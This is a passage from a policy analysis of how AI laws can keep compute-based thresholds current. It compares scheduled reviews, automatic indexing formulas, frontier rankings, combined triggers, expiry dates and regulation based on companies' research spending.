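Most proposals for national laws include ways to update the threshold as methods improve. A scheduled review prevents officials from overlooking an outdated threshold, as American officials did with a computer export limit until 2006. Erben and colleagues want the EU to review its threshold twice a year, and California already requires annual advice on its threshold. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a worldwide cap, with an expert panel that meets regularly and regulators who can revise the cap quickly.

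A review needs skilled staff, leaves developers somewhat uncertain before each decision, and may not change anything. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference every five years but have never amended the treaty, although Scher and colleagues note that the conferences have helped adapt how it works. The Montreal Protocol's reviews had more effect on the rules because the governments receiving the scientific advice could also adopt an adjustment. In California, the department that writes the yearly report can't change the threshold.

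### Letting a formula set the number

Automatic indexing avoids the delay between advice and decision. American merger law has used it since 2005. The deal size above which companies may have to notify the government changes each year with gross national product, and it rose from $50 million to $126.4 million by 2025 without a vote in Congress. The formula is easy to apply because a government office publishes the gross national product figure and no single company has much influence over it.

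For AI, lawmakers would first have to choose what the formula should follow. Suppose a legislature had set a threshold in March 2023 at a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4, then the largest known training run. One version of the formula would keep the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run. The other would divide the threshold by 3 each year, the cautious rate in the drift formula, to keep it at the same level of ability.

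| Date | Largest known run (FLOP) | Threshold indexed to the largest run | Threshold indexed to constant ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 2.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| September 2026 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 5 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^22 |

By September 2026 the two thresholds would have differed by a factor of about 1,100. The one indexed to the largest run would have risen 24-fold and then stopped, because no larger run was known, while the one indexed to ability would have fallen by a factor of 47 and kept falling.

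Indexing the threshold to the largest training run keeps it from covering too many models, because older and smaller ones drop out as the largest runs grow. Erben and colleagues considered this formula but preferred regular review, partly because companies choose what to disclose. A single wasteful training run could also raise the threshold for everyone, even if more efficient models were just as dangerous.

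Indexing to ability prevents under-inclusion. Al Ramiah and colleagues support a version that uses measurements instead of a fixed rate. Regulators would give models a broad set of tests and lower the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than before. If a score that once took 10^25 FLOP now took 2 × 10^24, the threshold could fall to 2 × 10^24, or lower to allow for errors. The tests would only track how efficient training has become. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not want regulators to use them to decide directly which models are dangerous, because tests can miss unknown risks.

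This version would cover more and more small developers. A threshold of 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP is below the 10^23 that the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models, and 16 H100s could reach it in about a month. The tests also become too easy and need replacing, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. A formula based on the tests would still need regular human judgment.

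### Following the most advanced models

A law can also define its scope by rank, without a formula. Erben and colleagues want the EU threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and California's law calls for a definition that reflects the frontier of AI development. Ranking keeps the number of covered models manageable, and regulators can rank models by ability as well as by compute. A ranking by ability would cover the efficient Claude models of 2026.

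Developers would find it harder to plan, because a model's legal status would depend partly on what competitors released. More seriously, a model can drop out of the ranking without becoming any safer. A drug law on the same principle would have released morphine from control once enough stronger opioids were on the market. Ranking therefore suits a law meant to give early warning of new abilities, but is a poor fit for one meant to control everyone who has a dangerous ability, unless society has learned to defend itself by the time older models drop out.

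### Using several measures

Combining compute with other measures can make up for its weaknesses as a proxy, but the effect depends on whether a rule applies when all the thresholds are met or when any one of them is. The US chip rule of October 2022 applied only to chips that met two conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it with chips that met only one. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a group of chips needs monitoring if it exceeds either the limit on computing power or the limit on memory. A designer whose chips exceeded both limits could not avoid monitoring by reducing only one of the two.

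Pistillo and co-authors support combining compute with other measures, and the EU AI Act allows it. If a rule covered any model that exceeded either 10^25 FLOP of training compute or a set score on a test of dangerous abilities, efficient training alone would not exempt a very capable model like DeepSeek-V3.

Adding measures makes a rule more complex. Al Ramiah and colleagues considered memory speed and the connections between chips as additional triggers, but thought these too variable for the main rule and suggested them for secondary checks. Each new measure can also become outdated, so officials have more numbers to maintain. If exceeding any one limit triggers the rule, a single badly outdated limit is enough to bring in harmless models.

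### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether a rule is still worth having. It mainly helps with over-inclusive rules, which can otherwise stay in force for years because nobody gets around to repealing them. The House draft by Obernolte and Trahan includes an expiry date, but only for its ban on state AI laws.

Expiry dates have a mixed record in the United States. The deadlines on the temporary control of fentanyl relatives kept the issue on Congress's agenda, but one failed vote could have let the control lapse. The Export Administration Act, the legal basis for the 1990s limits on computer exports, had an expiry date that was meant to encourage a new law. The Act expired in 1994 without one, and presidents kept the controls in force for years under emergency powers.

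If the whole law expires at the deadline, companies that dislike it only have to block its renewal. If only the number expires and a stricter default replaces it, the same companies have a reason to ask for an update. The 1931 presumption against new drugs created a similar incentive. A strict default could burden harmless developers if officials missed the deadline, so the law would need a quick way to grant exceptions.

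### Regulating companies instead of models

A law can base its duties on a company's size or research spending, without deciding which of the company's models are dangerous. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper. They suggested annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. California and New York use revenue, but only as a second test after compute.

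The main advantage of a threshold based on research spending is that a company cannot escape it by training more efficiently. If a law covered every AI developer that spent more than $1 billion a year on research, it would apply to a large company's models whether they took 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP to train. It would also cover risks from models the company used internally and from several models working together. A dollar threshold also goes out of date much more slowly than a compute threshold. With inflation of 3 per cent a year, a fixed dollar amount loses about 14 per cent of its value in five years. If methods improve threefold each year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of 243 over the same period.

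Spending, too, is hard to define. A company could move research to an affiliate or classify it as ordinary product development, so the law would need accounting rules for both. A large company that used AI only for weather forecasts might also face duties that made little sense for its work. Supporters can answer that large companies can better afford the cost, and that regulators could exempt research on narrow uses.

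The larger gap is in the coverage of small developers. As training gets cheaper, more of them can build models that once required a very large budget. A company threshold covers only the biggest spenders, so it still misses these developers.

Lawmakers could apply duties to any company that exceeded either a spending limit or a compute threshold. The spending limit would cover efficient models from large companies, and the compute threshold would cover a start-up that rented enough chips for a very large training run. A small developer with an unusually efficient method would still fall below both, so officials would also need the power to designate a model based on evidence of its capabilities.
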